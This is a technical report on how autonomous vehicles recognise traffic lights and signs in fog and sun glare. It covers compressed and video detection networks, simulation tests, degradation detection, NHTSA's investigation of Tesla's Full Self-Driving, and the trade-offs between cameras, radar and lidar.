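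Older results are also mixed. *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs* (2025) cites work in which networks that used fewer bits per number were less robust to natural image defects. In *Robustness in Compressed Neural Networks for Object Detection* (2021), pruning, which removes the less important parts of a network, reduced the accuracy of detectors trained on daytime images about as much by day as at night. In *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs* (2024), most pruned image classifiers handled defects at least as well as the originals, though one did worse after heavy pruning.

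Compression can sharply reduce a detector's precision even without bad weather. *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety* (2026) reports that a large detector for pedestrians and other road users had a precision of 0.718 before compression and 0.546 when compressed to 8 bits. A network about a quarter of the size, trained to imitate the large one, reached 0.748 at 8 bits.

These studies suggest that 8-bit networks lose somewhat more accuracy than full-precision ones in noisy images, such as those taken at night, and perhaps little more in light fog. The choice of network may matter more than the number of bits, since some uncompressed detectors in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* lost nearly twice as large a share of their score in real rain as others did. None of these studies compares full-precision and compressed traffic-light detectors in real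 fog or glare.

### ViTLR, a video network on a cheap chip

*Video-based Traffic Light Recognition by Rockchip RV1126 for Autonomous Driving* (Fan, Kong and colleagues, 2025) presents ViTLR, a network designed for a chip that performs only 2 trillion operations a second. ViTLR finds the traffic lights in the latest image and identifies their states, using that image and a few earlier ones.

ViTLR first uses part of an existing detector, YOLOX, to extract features such as edges and colours from each image. It then combines the features from all the images and detects lights in the result. Video networks often do this with a transformer, which compares every part of the input with every other part. The RV1126 supports only a limited set of operations and works best with convolutions, which apply a small filter across the image. Fan and colleagues therefore built a network with a transformer's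 overall structure almost entirely from convolutions.

They tested versions that use three and five images on the German DTLD dataset and on their own dataset from four Chinese cities.

| Version | mAP, Germany | Images per second, Germany | mAP, China | Images per second, China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three images | 0.707 | 10.6 | 0.796 | 25.2 |
| Five images | 0.727 | 8.5 | 0.858 | 13.2 |

The headline speed of more than 25 images a second therefore applies only to the three-image version on the Chinese data. Both datasets contain 15 images a second, so the chip would have to skip almost a third of them on the German data. The images are nearly the same size in both datasets, and Fan and colleagues do not explain the difference in speed. The difference has little effect on stopping distance. Each image takes about 95 milliseconds at the slower speed instead of 40, which adds less than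 a metre at 50 km/h.

The best single-image network in the comparison, DETR, scored 0.703 on the German data and 0.763 on the Chinese data. Using three images brought almost no gain on the German data and a modest gain on the Chinese data, where five images brought a clear gain. The results table includes no single-image version of ViTLR, so some of that gain may come from its design rather than from the extra images.

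ViTLR's accuracy stayed fairly steady at distances up to 100 metres, which covers the dry-road stopping distances calculated above. Fan and colleagues also compared the networks on lights that were partly hidden, cut off at the edge of the image, blurred or very small. ViTLR did best in all four cases, with the largest advantage on hidden and cut-off lights. They show these results in a chart without exact scores, and they did not test fog or glare separately.

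### Why ten images can fail together

A camera that takes 20 images a second captures ten in half a second. Glare can spoil all ten, while a lamp post that hides a traffic light for a tenth of a second spoils only two, and the network can still read the light in the other eight.

Suppose a network misses a light in 1 per cent of images. If each miss were independent, the chance of ten misses in a row would be $0.01^{10}$, or one in 100 billion billion. If the same glare caused every miss, a network that missed the first image would miss the other nine too, and the chance would be 1 per cent. A simple model covers the cases in between. Let $p$ be the miss rate and $\rho$ the correlation between one image and the next, from 0 to 1. The chance of missing all $n$ images is

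$$P = p\,[\,p + \rho(1-p)\,]^{\,n-1}$$

| Correlation | Chance of another miss after a miss | Chance of missing all ten | Approaches per complete failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10⁻¹⁸ % | 10²⁰ |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 0.002% | 47,000 |
| 0.9 | 90.1% | 0.39% | 256 |
| 1 | 100% | 1% | 100 |

The average miss rate is 1 per cent in every row, so a test on separate images could not tell these four networks apart.

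Sun glare probably belongs near the bottom of the table, judging by simple geometry. Suppose a lamp is 5 metres above a flat road, the camera is at 1.3 metres, and the sun is directly behind the lamp when the car is 100 metres away. As the car approaches, the lamp rises in the image while the sun stays in place, but the car has to drive about 20 metres before the lamp has moved by the sun's width of half a degree. At 50 km/h that takes 1.4 seconds, or 29 images, far longer than the nine-detection memory in the Karlsruhe car. The haze around the sun hides the lamp for longer still, and if the car stops with the sun behind the lamp, the glare may persist until the traffic light changes.

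*Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles* (Joshi, Koda and Phadke, 2025) makes the same distinction between disturbances that affect one image and those that persist. Voting across images mainly helps with the first kind.

Lazar and colleagues found that following signs from image to image raised the share detected in their harder scenes only from 73 to 74 per cent. Two standard trackers lowered it to 68 and 69 per cent because they lost distant signs. The gain was probably small partly because a sign too small or faint to detect in one image usually remains so in the next.

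Combining images did more to correct misread signs in *Beyond Benchmarks*. Voting on the last five labels, then holding the winner unless strong contrary evidence appeared, raised one detector's accuracy from 64.8 to 75.3 per cent. The same additions lowered another detector's accuracy from 72.9 to 67.0 per cent, partly because the tracker discarded some of its uncertain detections. Holding a label suits signs better than traffic lights, because a system that holds "green" will be late to detect red.

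### From recorded drives to the road

Developers can test the whole system in stages, each of which adds something the previous one lacked or makes dangerous situations safe to try.

| Test | How it works | What it can show | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay on the target chip | The car's chip processes recorded drives at their original speed | Delay, heat, and missed or misread lights | The car cannot respond |
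| Hardware in the loop | A simulator feeds artificial sensor signals to the car's real computer | Lost images, timing faults, behaviour after a sensor fails | Artificial images |
| Closed-loop simulation | The software drives a virtual car, and its actions change the next image | Whether the car stops, including in rare or dangerous scenes | Simplified weather, cameras and tyres |
| Test track | A real car drives through staged scenes, sometimes with artificial rain or fog | Real braking on a wet surface | Few scenes and little traffic |
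| Public road | The car drives in ordinary traffic, at first with a safety driver | Problems nobody thought to stage | Rare events, and weather that nobody controls |

The difference between an open and a closed loop matters most for late recognition. Suppose a human driver braked for a red light in a recorded drive. If the software detects the light two seconds late in an open-loop replay, the recorded car slows down anyway and the next images look normal. In a closed loop, the virtual car keeps its speed for those two seconds and may cross the stop line.

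Engineers can also use the stages in reverse. When a car fails on the road, they can replay the recording on the car's chip to find the cause, then recreate the scene in simulation with thicker fog or a lower sun. Simulation reduces the need to wait for rare events on the road, although the number of miles needed to prove safety is a separate problem.

### Stop signs in simulated fog and low sun

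*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of stop-sign recognition run at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A virtual car approached a stop sign at a constant 30 mph (48 km/h) while five detectors, two from the YOLO family and three from the DETR family, processed its camera images.

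The first 972 scenarios combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with a sign that was either fully visible or hidden to one of three degrees. Another 1,056 scenarios added more extreme weather and more obstacles, including trees, graffiti and altered signs. The detectors passed if their average confidence reached 0.75 by the time the car was 25.55 metres from the sign and stayed at least that high.

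Of the weather settings, fog and low sun had the greatest effect. Scenarios with a clearly visible sign in good weather passed easily, as did a "significant portion" of the others, but Vassilev and colleagues concentrate on the failures. In the table, the altered sign differs from a normal one in contrast, texture and colour.

| Scene | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Reliable only from about |
|---|---|---|
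| Altered sign in clear daylight | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Altered sign, facing a low sun | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Altered sign, 71% fog and low sun | 0.02 | 11–12 m |
| Sign partly behind a tree, heavy rain and 57% fog | 0.70 | 8 m |
| Sign partly behind an ambulance, clear weather | 0 | 13.5 m |

Recognising the sign at 12 metres is far too late, because with the one-second reaction time in the study's example, the car travels 13.4 metres before it starts to brake.

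The comparison between the first two rows tests dusk more than glare, because the "glare" scene places the sun 10 degrees below the horizon, where a real sun could not shine into the camera. The study uses the same setting elsewhere to represent night. Glare seems to add nothing to the effect of the altered sign in these rows, but this is weak evidence about real glare. The fog result is more informative, although the fog density is again given as a percentage, with no visibility in metres.

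The pass mark is also lenient because it assumes a dry road and braking at about 7 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop. At 3 m/s² with a half-second delay, the car would need 37 metres to stop. The researchers' own formula gives a stopping distance of 50.7 metres on wet asphalt, but they kept the dry-road mark for scenes with heavy rain. A detector could therefore pass in simulated rain and still recognise the sign too late for the car to stop.

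CARLA can run a closed loop, but in this experiment the car kept its speed regardless of the detectors' output. Vassilev and colleagues also note that CARLA simplifies weather and leaves out the motion blur of a real camera at speed.

Two runs in a real car checked the results, with a human driving and a person standing partly in front of the sign. At 10 mph, detection confidence rose above 0.75 at 28 metres, then fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at 10 metres before it recovered. At 25 mph, all five detectors missed the sign until the car was inside its 19-metre stopping distance. The runs confirm that such failures occur outside the simulator, but two runs in clear view of a camera are too few to estimate how often, and neither tested fog or glare.

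### A driving model that explains its path, in fog

Some newer systems replace separate recognition and planning with a single vision-language-action model, which turns camera images into a planned path and a written explanation. Priyadershi and Frtunikj of the chipmaker NVIDIA tested one called Alpamayo R1, which has 10 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). For each of 1,996 recorded scenes, the model planned the next 6.4 seconds of driving as 64 points. They compared its plan for the clear images with its plans after they added artificial noise, darkness, brightness or fog to the same images.

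Heavy fog, with a visibility of about 100 metres, hardly changed the average error. The planned path was on average 2.00 metres from the human driver's path with clear images and 2.09 metres with foggy ones. Yet heavy fog shifted the planned path by more than 5 metres, by the researchers' measure, in 47 per cent of the scenes, and light fog, with a visibility of about 500 metres, did so in 18 per cent. Such shifts can leave the average error almost unchanged because a path may move from one side of the human driver's path to the other and remain just as far from it.

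Two paths can reach the 5-metre threshold without ever being 5 metres apart, because the measure adds the squared distances at all 64 points and takes the square root. A constant shift of about 0.6 metres would reach it, as would a steady drift that ends with the paths about 1.1 metres apart. Either could take a car over a lane marking, but neither is the multi-lane departure that Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest. Scenes with stop signals were among the most sensitive to the image defects overall, with an average error up to 0.36 metres higher.

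The written explanation changed in 34 per cent of the scenes in heavy fog. Across all eight kinds of degradation, the path shifted by an average of 21.8 metres on the same measure when the explanation changed and 4.1 metres when it did not. In one example, the instruction changed from keeping a distance from the car ahead to keeping to the lane because nothing needed attention, with no sign of uncertainty in the wording.

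A changed explanation might therefore serve as a warning. In heavy fog it accompanied 60 per cent of the large shifts and gave false alarms in 10 per cent of the other scenes. But the test needed a clear image of each scene for comparison, which a car in fog doesn't have.

This was also an open-loop test, so a bad plan could not put the car in a worse position or be corrected using the next image. To represent sun glare, the test made the whole image 1.6 times as bright but added no haze or flare around a light source.

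The model is far too slow to drive a car in this form. It took 8 to 15 seconds per image on an A100, a powerful data-centre processor, and a car at 50 km/h travels 111 to 208 metres in that time. To be usable, the model would need to be heavily compressed or replaced by a smaller network trained to imitate it, and Priyadershi and Frtunikj do not establish how either would perform in fog.

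## Detecting that the cameras cannot see, and what can take over

A car in fog has no clear image of the same scene to compare with its foggy one, so it has to use the foggy image or other sensors to determine whether its cameras still show enough to drive by. This function, called degradation detection, triggers a warning or a safer manoeuvre when the sensor data is too poor.

Seeing well, detecting poor visibility, and responding in time are separate abilities. Suppose fog cuts visibility to 50 metres while a car is travelling at 80 km/h. A car with excellent cameras that cannot detect the fog keeps its speed and may be unable to stop for whatever appears. A car with ordinary cameras that detects the fog at once can slow to just under 50 km/h, the speed at which a car using the network in the earlier example could still stop for a red light. If its software takes ten seconds to confirm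 the fog, the car travels 222 metres at 80 km/h before it begins to slow.

### How software notices a bad image

The simplest checks count the saturated pixels in the image, measure how much brightness varies between neighbouring pixels, or look for sharp edges, which fog and water drops soften. These checks are fast, but they can give false alarms, because a snow-covered field also has low contrast and an unlit road has few sharp edges even on a clear night.

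Esfahani and Wang built a glare detector on the fact that glare is bright, nearly colourless and even. For each pixel, they multiply three numbers:

$$G = I\,(1-S)\,(1-C)$$

Here $I$ is the pixel's brightness, $S$ is the strength of its colour, and $C$ is the contrast in the 17-by-17-pixel square around it. On a scale from 0 to 1, a patch of sun haze might have values of 0.98, 0.02 and 0.05, giving a $G$ of 0.91. A red lamp with values of 0.86, 0.86 and 0.30 scores only 0.08. But the sunlit side of a white lorry, with values of 0.90, 0.03 and 0.05, scores 0.83, so this measure alone can hardly separate it from glare.

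A neural network then marks the glare using this map and the original image. In tests on 200 labelled images, the version that found the most glare marked 76 per cent of the glare pixels, but 55 per cent of the pixels it marked were not glare. A version with different inputs cut that share to 49 per cent but found only 65 per cent of the glare. Newer networks would probably do better than these from 2021. The images came from web searches for "glare" and "sun glare", so the test can't measure how often the detector would raise a false alarm on an ordinary drive.

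A car can also predict glare. Esfahani and Wang describe an earlier method by Andalibi and Chandler that calculates where the sun will appear in the image from GPS, the sun's position in the sky, the car's heading and the slope of the road. A car could use the same calculation to anticipate glare before it turns a corner into a low sun. The calculation doesn't account for headlights or sunlight reflected from a window.

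Dirt on a lens stays in the same place in the image while the scene moves past, so software can find it by comparing images over several seconds. Moisture over the whole lens is harder to identify because it blurs the whole image, much as fog does. The two need different responses, since a heater can clear moisture from the lens but can't clear fog from the road. Electrek, a news site that has long criticised Tesla's reliance on cameras, reports in *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* that condensation can form between a Tesla camera's lens and its cover, and that the car sometimes fails to detect it.

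Comparing detections with a stored map is a more direct test. If a car normally detects mapped traffic lights from 170 metres away but has just detected several only from 77 metres, its detection range has more than halved, whatever the cause. Under the earlier assumption that the network needs 10 per cent of a lamp's direct light, the visibility would be about 100 metres. Country roads may have too few mapped objects for this test.

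Williams (2025), in *The SET Perceptual Factors Framework*, proposes predicting the loss of performance from its causes. A model would take the state of the camera, the weather, the light and the type of object to be detected, and output the probability that the network will detect that object. Its inputs could come from a light sensor or an online weather report. An output such as "90 per cent in heavy rain" would be much more useful to a planner than a general warning, because the planner could choose a speed to match. The framework is still a concept, and Williams reports no experiments with it.

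### Why confidence can stay high when the network is wrong

There are several reasons not to rely on falling confidence scores to detect fog, even though a recognition network already gives each detection a score.

One is the arithmetic. Many networks give each class a raw score $z$ and turn the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a lamp in clear air scores 9 for red, 4 for yellow and 2 for green. Softmax gives red a probability of 99.2 per cent. If fog removes much of the evidence and lowers every score by 8, to 1, −4 and −6, the probability of red is still 99.2 per cent, because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. Some detectors score each class separately, which avoids this particular problem.

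Another reason is that ordinary training teaches a network to give high scores to the right answers on its training images, most of which show clear weather, but does little to teach it to give low scores on images unlike those. A round green flare spot made by the lens has the shape and colour of a green lamp, so the network may give it a high score for the same reasons it gives one to a real lamp. The driving model that Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested in artificial fog also changed its explanation with no sign of doubt in the wording.

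A detector gives confidence scores only to the objects it finds, so a traffic light it misses gets no score. If glare turns the whole image white, the detector may return an empty list, just as it would for an empty road, and monitoring only detection confidence would not reveal the failure.

Comparing different kinds of sensor avoids this. If radar reports a stopped object 60 metres ahead and the cameras show nothing, one is wrong, and a glare detector can help decide which. Running two networks on the same camera image is a weaker check, because both lose the same information where the image is saturated.

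### False alarms against missed ones

Every detector of this sort needs a threshold, and changing it to reduce missed detections increases false alarms. Suppose someone drives for an hour a day over four and a half years, about 100,000 minutes, and the cameras are dangerously degraded in 100 of those minutes. A sensitive setting catches 95 per cent of the degraded minutes but gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of the clear ones. A strict setting catches 70 per cent and gives a false alarm in 0.1 per cent.

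| Setting | Degraded minutes caught | Degraded minutes missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Alarms per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 95 | 5 | 999 | 9% | 4.6 |
| Strict | 70 | 30 | 100 | 41% | 0.7 |

Bad visibility is rare in this example, so even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. A driver who gets several warnings a week, nine out of ten of them false, may learn to ignore them. If the car brakes instead of warning, each false alarm could cause a rear-end collision.

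The software can also wait for the poor image to persist before it reacts, which prevents many false alarms but delays the response. At 100 km/h, a driver who needs 3 seconds to look up and start braking, and who then brakes at 6 m/s², travels 148 metres before stopping. A warning one second before the collision leaves only 28 metres. In fog with 100 metres of visibility, neither the driver nor the cameras can see a stopped car early enough, so the system has to react to the fog itself.

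### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

The most detailed public record of this kind of failure comes from the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which is investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD is a Level 2 system that uses only cameras to detect what is ahead.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | Tesla begins to drop radar and installs degradation detection by software update |
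| 28 November 2023 | A Tesla using FSD strikes and kills a pedestrian |
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla reports that crash to NHTSA |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla starts to develop an update to its degradation detection |
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation |
| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA upgrades it to an engineering analysis |
| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla 24 requests for information |
| 6 August 2026 | NHTSA extends the deadline for eight of them to 23 September |

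The investigation began with four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). One crash killed a pedestrian and another caused an injury. The fatal crash involved a 2021 Model Y in Rimrock, Arizona, according to Fortune (2024). The investigation covered an estimated 2.41 million vehicles.

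By March 2026 NHTSA had identified nine crashes, including the fatal one. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which summarizes the preliminary phase at its close, concludes that in the crashes reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, again with a late warning or none. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

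By then the agency had changed its description of the problem. In 2024 it was investigating whether FSD reacted properly to poor visibility. In 2026 the alleged defect was that FSD failed to detect when its cameras could not see well and to warn the driver. A car with quite limited cameras could avoid this defect by warning the driver early enough.

Tesla analysed the nine crashes and told NHTSA that its updated degradation detection "may have affected" three of them if the cars had had it. Tesla did not say that the update would have prevented those three crashes, and its statement implies that it identified no likely effect on the other six. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

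NHTSA also believes that crashes may have been under-reported, because Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that kept it from identifying all the relevant crashes uniformly. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the new phase, adds six recent incidents that may be related and raises concerns about the updated system as well as the original one. It covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles that have FSD, whether or not they have failed.

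We can't calculate a failure rate from nine crashes, because nobody has published how far cars have driven on FSD in fog, dust or glare. The files also don't show that a warning would have prevented any particular crash, since a driver can see fog without one. But in its later letter to Tesla, the agency notes that the drivers may not have known that conditions had exceeded FSD's abilities or that they had to step in.

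### What the agency asked for in July 2026

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for many of the figures that an outsider would need to judge a degradation detector. For each condition in which FSD hands control to the driver, Tesla must state four time intervals:

- from the moment the fog, dust or glare comes into view until the system recognises it
- from that recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or to disengage
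- from the first detection until any alert to the driver
- from the alert until the system disengages

Tesla must also describe the conditions that the system cannot recognise at all.

Under another request, Tesla has to supply the greatest distances at which the system can detect an object and at which it can classify one, in clear air, fog, smoke, and glare or direct sunlight. It also has to state how accurately the system measures relative speed in each condition. Where severity varies, it has to supply known parameters such as the visibility range. Tests with artificial weather usually lack these figures in metres. Combined with a car's speed and braking, these figures would show whether the car can stop within the distance it can see.

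The letter defines reduced visibility as a condition that the vehicle cannot clear for itself. This may exclude ordinary rain and darkness, because a car has wipers and headlights. It may also exclude some light sources that the camera can handle by adjusting its exposure. Raindrops on a camera without a wiper would presumably still count.

Several of the agency's requests concern the balance between false alarms and missed detections. It wants the numbers of true and false detections for two versions of Tesla's software, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and the thresholds and any changes to them. It asks what Tesla did to reduce false braking in poor visibility and whether those changes increased missed detections. It also asks why Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. A quieter alert makes false alarms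 less annoying, but a driver who is looking elsewhere is more likely to miss a real one.

On the day it sent this letter, the agency closed a separate investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, as Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports. That is some reason, though a weak one, to tolerate a few more false alarms if they prevent missed alarms. The braking case was not specifically about poor visibility, and a system that brakes for every patch of haze could be more dangerous than the one in those cars.

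Tesla originally had until 12 August to answer everything. NHTSA gave it six more weeks for eight requests, including those on the crashes, false braking and its new camera processing, according to the agency's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). Its answers on warning times and detection distances were still due on 12 August. The public may not see the answers. Tesla claimed confidentiality for all of an earlier reply, so that reply has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

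The investigation has not yet led to a recall or been closed. Digital Trends (2026), in an overview written after a crash in mid-October, lists it without an outcome. It is now in engineering analysis, the last stage before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall. Electrek reports that this stage usually takes up to 18 months, which would mean a decision by about September 2027.

A separate NHTSA investigation, described in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), deals more directly with traffic lights. It concerns FSD's ability to detect and respond to traffic signals, signs and lane markings, and follows allegations that cars had broken traffic laws. Its findings could show whether misread signals are a problem in good visibility too.

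### Tesla's case

Tesla's first defence is that FSD requires a driver. A footnote on its website states that the driver must actively supervise and that FSD doesn't make the car autonomous. That is correct under the SAE levels, which make the driver of a Level 2 car responsible for noticing fog. NHTSA's letter cites this footnote alongside 15 examples of public statements, including Tesla's claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and chief executive Elon Musk's claim that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believed either claim would have less reason to take over in fog.

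According to NHTSA, the company also said on an earnings call in April 2025 that a breakthrough called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation its cameras suffer in glare. The name suggests that the network works from the sensor's raw readings instead of a finished picture. This could help considerably, because the processing that makes a picture look natural often discards detail in very bright and very dark areas.

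The claim that it eliminates the effect of glare altogether is harder to believe. A saturated pixel holds no more information in raw form than in a finished picture, and haze inside the lens can still hide a faint lamp. The feature also would not restore light that fog or dust has blocked. Tesla has published no test that would settle this. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its test results, a list of the cars that have the feature, and an assessment of whether the feature would have helped in each crash.

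Tesla also points to its overall safety record. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) reports the company's figures of 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged, against about 699,000 for the average US driver. Teslas driven by hand, with safety features such as automatic emergency braking, went about 2.1 million miles between major collisions. FSD's advantage is about seven times over the average driver, but only 2.4 to 2.7 times over these similar cars. The figures cover all weather, so a system could achieve them and still be worse than a person in fog. Drivers may also switch FSD off when the weather turns bad, which would leave it with the easier miles.

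### Cameras alone, or with radar and lidar

Tesla removed the forward radar from its cars in 2021. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) reports that Tesla engineers warned Musk that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes. Musk told the site's editor in private messages that cameras had become so good that radar made the combined signal worse. He conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said that no such radar existed at the time, which the editor disputed.

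The extra sensors have a physical advantage over cameras in the conditions that NHTSA is investigating. A car radar's waves are about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times as wide as a typical fog droplet, so they pass through fog almost undisturbed. Lidar, however, uses near-infrared light, which fog scatters much as it scatters visible light, and the pulse has to travel there and back, like a headlight's beam.

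| Sensor | Low sun | Fog | Darkness | Shows a signal's colour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Can lose part of the image | Loses distant objects | Depends on lamps and headlights | Yes |
| Lidar | Little affected | Loses range | Unaffected | No |
| Radar | Unaffected | Almost unaffected | Unaffected | No |

Musk's argument is strongest for older radars, which locate objects too coarsely to tell a metal sign above the road from a stopped car below it. Suppose that in glare the cameras miss 20 per cent of obstacles and the radar independently misses 5 per cent. Suppose also that over 1,000 kilometres the cameras report one nonexistent obstacle and the radar reports ten.

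| Rule | Obstacles missed in glare | False alarms per 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| Use the cameras alone | 20% | 1 |
| Brake if either sensor reports an obstacle | 1% | 11 |
| Brake only if both do | 24% | Close to 0 |

Braking when either the cameras or the radar signal an obstacle removes nearly all the misses in glare, but causes eleven times as many false alarms. That would not be worthwhile in clear weather, because if the cameras missed only one obstacle in a thousand, the radar could prevent few further misses. A better system would rely mainly on the cameras in clear air and give the radar more weight in glare. Esfahani and Wang recommend something similar for estimating a vehicle's own position, with more weight on lidar or motion sensors once the software has detected glare. So a car with several kinds of sensor also needs degradation detection to determine which ones to rely on.

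Better radar weakens Musk's argument, because fewer false detections reduce the drawback of using radar alongside cameras. Electrek reports that high-resolution imaging radar is now widely available. Radar would probably have helped in the crashes where FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead, since cars reflect radio waves strongly and radar measures their distance and speed directly. It is less clear that radar would have saved the pedestrian in Arizona, because people reflect radio waves much more weakly.

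An internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us" might contain better evidence. NHTSA considers it relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system and has asked for the tests, data and internal messages behind it. Electrek thinks it almost certainly shows that radar detects things that cameras miss, but the document is not public and Electrek is guessing from the title.

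Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service, uses cameras, radar and lidar together. In August 2026 its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov showed recordings of children and dogs running on a dark road, which the lidar tracked clearly but the cameras did not, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026). Waymo chose the examples, but they fit how the sensors work, since lidar supplies its own light.

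The dispute is also about cost, because every added sensor makes a low price harder to reach. Musk intends to sell Tesla's two-seat Cybercab for about 30,000 dollars or less, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Edges Lower After Regulator Asks If Wheel-Less Cybercab Can Be Driven*. Cameras alone may be enough if the car reliably recognises when they fail and can then stop safely. The NHTSA findings give reason to doubt that Tesla's cars could do this when those crashes happened.

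### Who reads the traffic light?

Radar can detect a lorry standing at a junction, and lidar can locate the traffic signal's housing, but neither shows whether the light is red. In glare, these sensors therefore reduce the risk of hitting something much more than the risk of driving through a red light. A car whose cameras cannot see the signal needs another source of information about its colour.

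A second camera mounted one metre to the side of the first sees a lamp 100 metres away shifted by 0.57 degrees relative to the sun. This shift is slightly wider than the sun's disc, so a lamp that is in front of the disc for the first camera may appear just beside it for the second. The haze around the sun would still be strong there, and a camera with a higher dynamic range might help more.

Many junctions repeat the same traffic signal on a second post or on the far side of the road. If the car's map groups the signals that govern one movement, as the Karlsruhe car's map does, the car can use whichever signal it can read. A low sun is unlikely to be behind all of them at once, but fog will dim them all.

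**Surrounding traffic.** Radar and lidar can show that cars in the next lane have stopped or that cross traffic is moving. Both suggest a red light and give the car a reason to stop. Surrounding traffic is hardly ever a sufficient reason to go, because the car ahead may be driving through a late yellow, or turning where the car behind is going straight.

A connected traffic light can broadcast by radio the state of each signal group and the time until it changes. Glare and fog don't affect the message, so it is the most complete substitute for a camera, but too few junctions have the equipment for a car to depend on it. The car must also know which signal group applies to its lane and be able to trust the sender.

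If all of these fail, the car can treat the unknown traffic light as red, as the Karlsruhe car does. But if the sun stays behind the light, the car may not know when to go. A remote operator watching through the same cameras can't read the light either, but may be better than the car at judging from the traffic whether it is safe to proceed.

### Slowing, stopping and suspending a driverless service

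Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals and relies on cameras alone, began carrying the public in parts of Austin, Texas, in September 2026, Asianet Newsable reports. When its cameras see too poorly, the vehicle or the company that runs it has to act, because there is no driver to respond to a warning light.

The mildest response is to slow down. With the braking and delay assumed earlier, a car with 25 metres of visibility would have to keep to about 34 km/h to stop for a traffic light. That speed is practical on a city street, but on a fast road the car becomes an obstacle for human drivers who haven't slowed and may not see it in the fog until they are close. Slowing also does little at a junction where the sun hides the traffic light, because the light may be just as hard to read at walking pace.

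If the car can't continue safely even at low speed, it has to reach a minimal risk condition, preferably off the road. It needs some visibility to find a clear shoulder or a free parking space, so it should begin to stop when visibility is getting worse instead of waiting for the cameras to fail. A camera-only car that waits until its cameras are blind can do little but brake in its lane. Radar and lidar give a car more time to find a safer place to stop.

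The operator can also keep cars out of bad weather. When the forecast is bad, it can refuse new trips, finish the current ones and bring the cars back, or it can close only the affected roads. If one car measures thick fog on a bridge, the others can avoid it. These measures work best for conditions that cover a wide area and last for hours. Glare may last only a few minutes on a single street, so suspending service across a whole city makes little sense, but an operator could calculate in advance which streets face the setting sun and route cars around them.

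Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin shows how an operator can limit its hours to what the cameras can handle. The service ran from 6 a.m. to midnight when it opened in June 2025. It later closed at 10 p.m., and around the start of October 2026 Tesla moved closing time to 11 p.m. According to Amar Ujala, Musk said the main obstacle to longer hours was detecting animals in the dark, such as grey kittens on grey asphalt. Waymo's cars, which also have lidar and radar, run around the clock. The two services also differ in software and experience, so the extra sensors may not be the whole reason Waymo can run longer hours.

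Operators can avoid driving in darkness by setting a closing time, because sunset is predictable. But fog and dust can arrive during a trip, and then passengers depend on the car to detect them in time.

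## What safety validation requires before deployment

A passenger in a driverless car can't check whether it will notice fog or glare in time, so the company has to establish that it will before offering rides. Validation means gathering evidence that the whole vehicle is acceptably safe for its intended use. A benchmark score such as mean average precision (mAP) is only a small part of that evidence. Validation also has to cover braking on wet leaves, maps with outdated junction layouts, and remote operators who misjudge a scene.

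Type approval is an authority's decision that a vehicle design meets its rules, which allows the maker to sell that design. A maker can validate a car thoroughly without type approval, for example in the United States, where no federal agency approves cars before sale. An authority can also approve a poorly validated car if it doesn't know which tests to require.

### What the safety standards cover

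Four standards deal with different ways in which a self-driving car can become dangerous.

| Standard | Main concern | Example at a traffic light |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262:2018 | Faults in electronics and software | A fault freezes the camera image while the light is green |
| ISO 21448:2022 | Harm without a fault | The camera works as designed, but glare hides a red light |
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | Machine learning | The training images hardly ever show a signal in front of the sun |
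| UL 4600, third edition (2023) | The safety argument as a whole | Nobody considered sunlight reflected from a glass building |

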